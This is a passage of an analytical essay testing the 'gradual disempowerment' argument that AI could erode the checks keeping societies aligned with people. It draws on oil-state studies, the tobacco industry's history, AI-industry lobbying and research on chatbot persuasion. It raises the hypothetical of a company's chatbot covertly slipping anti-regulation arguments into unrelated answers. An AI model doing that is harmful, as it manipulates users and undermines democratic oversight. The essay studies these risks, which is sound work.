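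Kulveit and colleagues say that societal systems are "fairly aligned", but add in a footnote that they don't mean completely or in every instance. Their argument requires only that some alignment exists and that AI could remove it. If alignment is already low, people have less of it to lose, but they are also less able to defend themselves.

The criticism weakens the objection more than it weakens the paper. If American voters have so little independent influence over policy, something else must help to explain why most Americans still live fairly well. This is partly because voters and elites often want the same things. Implicit alignment may be another reason, in which case people rely more than they realise on a protection that AI would weaken.

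### All humans or most humans

The objection does fairly well against the claim that all humans would be disempowered. It needs only some people to keep control, and owners and political leaders would have money, authority and good advice to help them do so. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain how even these people would lose control, which requires a further step, such as AIs that keep the proceeds of their work or leaders who knowingly trade away the future.

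Those defences offer little to most people. A laid-off accountant who owns no shares has no capital income, and a truthful adviser can't change that. A small group's control over the economy and the state isn't a working check either, because the group can use the state to steer the economy towards its own interests.

Davidson does suggest a way to protect more people, a version of the citizens' shares that Duvenaud thought fragile. The state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. A government would then have to seize their property to cut people off, which is more conspicuous than cutting a benefit.

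Even without such a scheme, keeping everyone alive might cost the very rich only a small part of their fortunes. Davidson thinks it would be cheap, at least if people limited how many children they had. But the rich would decide, and a co-author worried that some of them would rather spend the resources on a supposed successor to humanity, such as AIs trained to imitate people at their best.

The remaining protection for most people is political action of the kind Jedlička describes, and it would be most useful early. Trammell argues that unless the rich become unusually generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme under full automation. The longer governments waited to introduce this tax, the more power the people who would pay it would have to block it.

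## What does the evidence show about these checks?

All the evidence about these checks is indirect, because it comes from societies that still need people's work. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded largely by resources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a government that lives on taxes from AI, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison. But political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic.

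### Do governments with oil money answer to their citizens less?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using democracy scores from 0 to 10. Countries whose economies relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and their initial level of democracy. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, roughly the typical gap between a country and the average, went with a fall of 0.49 points. The estimated effect was larger in poor countries. By Ross's estimate, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

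Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Farming employs many people, and most of the money goes to them rather than to the treasury, so this result fits the idea that governments answer to the people they need.

The results on tax fit less well. Kulveit and colleagues' example of redistribution relies on governments answering to the people they tax. Ross found that states that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic a year later. But allowing for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead. Oil money may also keep rulers in power by paying for patronage and soldiers, although Ross's measures of government and military spending explained even less of oil's effect.

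Oil states also differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. One remedy is "fixed effects", which in practice means comparing each country with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect under this method.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made comparisons of this kind with data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and to improve in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Across 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

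Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that many countries without oil also became more democratic after the 1970s, and did so faster, so an oil state could improve on its own past and still be held back by oil. They also found that the pattern changed around 1980. The table shows the chance of a transition to democracy in a given year, where an oil producer is a country whose oil was worth more than $100 per person.

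| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If the later rates held for 20 years, a dictatorship without oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic, and one with oil about 27%.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from nationalisation. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Dictators with this money could survive the wave of democratisation that followed. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove this, but if they are right, it is a historical example of a shifted burden, in which states curbed foreign shareholders' gains from oil and then became harder for their own citizens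 to check.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In one model, a large rise in oil income lowers democracy over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if the rise came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. But in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) judges that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

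That claim is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues need for today's democracies. Andersen and Ross themselves say that, on average, oil has no effect on countries that are already democratic. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they did not control for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Masi et al. (2024) found that resource income weakened states' ability to raise other revenue, but not where institutions constrained the executive.

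### Norway and Guyana

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not spoil. The Storting's *Milestones in Norway's democratic history* dates universal suffrage to 1898 for men and 1913 for women. Companies discovered North Sea oil in 1969, according to Geography Education's *The Geographic Roots of Norway's Economic Success* (2022). By then Norwegians could argue over the money through parties, courts and a free press. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* describes how the law defined the oil as common property before production began, and how the state took about 80% of the surplus profit and saved most of it in a fund.

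This supports the view that explicit alignment can survive a windfall. But the Norwegian state has always depended on its citizens. In its 2026 budget, the government planned to use oil-fund money equal to 26.8% of central government spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Most of the rest has to come from other revenue, including taxes on workers. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it still depends on its citizens, which is easier than managing one after that dependence ends.

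Guyana may become a harder test. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame winner-take-all politics and ethnic division, both much older than the oil, rather than a resource curse. They relied partly on 11 interviews, and Guyana hasn't had large oil revenues long enough to show their effects over a generation.

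Oil is also an imperfect stand-in for AI. Oil revenue can replace citizens' taxes, but an oil-rich dictator still needs human soldiers, police officers and engineers. AI could replace them too, so the oil studies may understate the danger from AI. Or they may overstate it, since many of the countries that will earn most from AI are long-established democracies, where oil has done little visible harm.

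Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have no vote in national elections, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

### Tobacco, and how long the correction took

Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry in one sentence, as an example of companies using their money to influence both the state and culture. It is a good example. In 1950 British and American researchers published strong evidence that smoking was linked to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising more research. They continued to cast doubt on the evidence for decades. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped the states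 from requiring a stronger one.

But the companies eventually lost much of this influence. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American television and radio in 1971. Non-smokers campaigned for smoke-free offices and aeroplanes, and in 1988 Californians voted to raise the tax on cigarettes. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco.

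According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and 11.5% in 2021. More than half of the decline therefore came before the 1998 settlement could have had any effect, and much of that earlier decline was due to science, taxes and changing manners.

People made this correction at nearly every stage, and some of them worked on the tobacco industry's side. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its internal documents, which reached Congress and the press in 1994. Scientists gathered the evidence, and elected attorneys general brought the cases. The tobacco companies settled Minnesota's case in 1998, when a jury was about to start deliberating.

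An automated company might have no employee like Merrell Williams. Firms now give AI the kind of legal document sorting he did, and an AI loyal to the company wouldn't smuggle the documents out. But an attorney general with AI could search millions of pages for evidence of fraud in a few days, and jurors and voters would keep their legal roles. Automation could still weaken the states' motive to sue. They sued partly to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, which gave them a financial interest in their citizens' health. A government that could neglect its citizens' health without harming itself would have less reason to sue.

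The correction was also slow. The national settlement came 48 years after the 1950 studies, and millions of smokers died in the meantime. Tobacco shows that companies can turn the state and culture against people's interests, and that people can reverse this. But the example is much less reassuring if AI changes the economy within a decade or two.

### Public opinion and the AI industry's money

A similar contest is under way over AI. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many technology companies wanted Congress to replace the state laws with a single national standard. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

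Supporters of pre-emption (using federal law to override state law) tried again later that year, but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the prospect of an expensive lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing new ones.

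By then, California had a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same month as the executive order. Both states had compromised. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after heavy lobbying by technology companies, and New York's governor had negotiated changes to the RAISE Act.

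The industry has also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it sees as excessive regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

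Madison would have welcomed this division among the companies, since it makes it harder for one interest to dominate. But Anthropic is an AI company too, and supporters of regulation who depend on its money may find it hard to oppose Anthropic.

Polls have repeatedly found that more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. Worried people have a motive to push back, as Jedlička expects, but they may vote on something that worries them more, such as rent. A political committee can exploit this by attacking a candidate over crime or immigration without mentioning AI. If its preferred candidate wins, that doesn't show that voters have come to share its view of regulation.

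The Senate vote is good evidence that the state could still resist the industry in 2025, but weaker evidence about the future, because nearly all the officials and campaigners who opposed the moratorium represented people who still worked and paid taxes. The industry's spending shows how a reversal could start. Companies that profit from AI use some of the profit to weaken AI rules, and weaker rules may then increase their profit. So far, though, they have met strong opposition and won only some of what they wanted.

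### Can AI change what people want?

Public opinion is a useful check only if it stays reasonably independent of the industry, and AI can already change minds in conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

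A company could also be more secretive and have its chatbot slip arguments against AI regulation into answers about other topics. Even if this swayed only one voter in a hundred, it could decide a close election.

Open persuasion is easier to resist because people can notice it, avoid it or ask a rival AI for the opposite case, and journalists can report on it. The greater danger to culture as a check would come if one company or government controlled most of the AI systems people talked to, because users might then hear the same argument from each system. The conspiracy experiment did not recreate that situation, or the years of conversation with friends and colleagues that usually shape people's political views.

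Persuasive AI could also help the checks. A campaign for a tax on AI profits could use it as easily as a campaign against one, if the campaign could afford a good model and the model's owner allowed this use. The experiment therefore shows that AI can change people's beliefs, but not that it would do so against their interests.

### Weakening or reversal?

The oil studies are mainly evidence that a check can weaken. They suggest that citizens have less influence over a government that doesn't need their money, at least if the government was already authoritarian. The nationalisations of the 1970s are closer to evidence that a check can reverse, because a correction to the economy may have strengthened dictators. Even then, the oil money seems to have kept bad governments in power more than it made good ones worse.

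Tobacco is the clearest case of reversal. The companies used their profits to spread doubt about the harms of smoking, which helped delay regulation and so protected those profits. Tobacco is also the clearest case of recovery, but the people who brought about the recovery still had jobs, votes and seats on juries. The fight over American AI laws has some of the same features, but the industry hasn't yet won it. None of these cases involved a reversal in a society that had stopped needing most of its people, so the evidence cannot settle whether people in such a society could still undo one.
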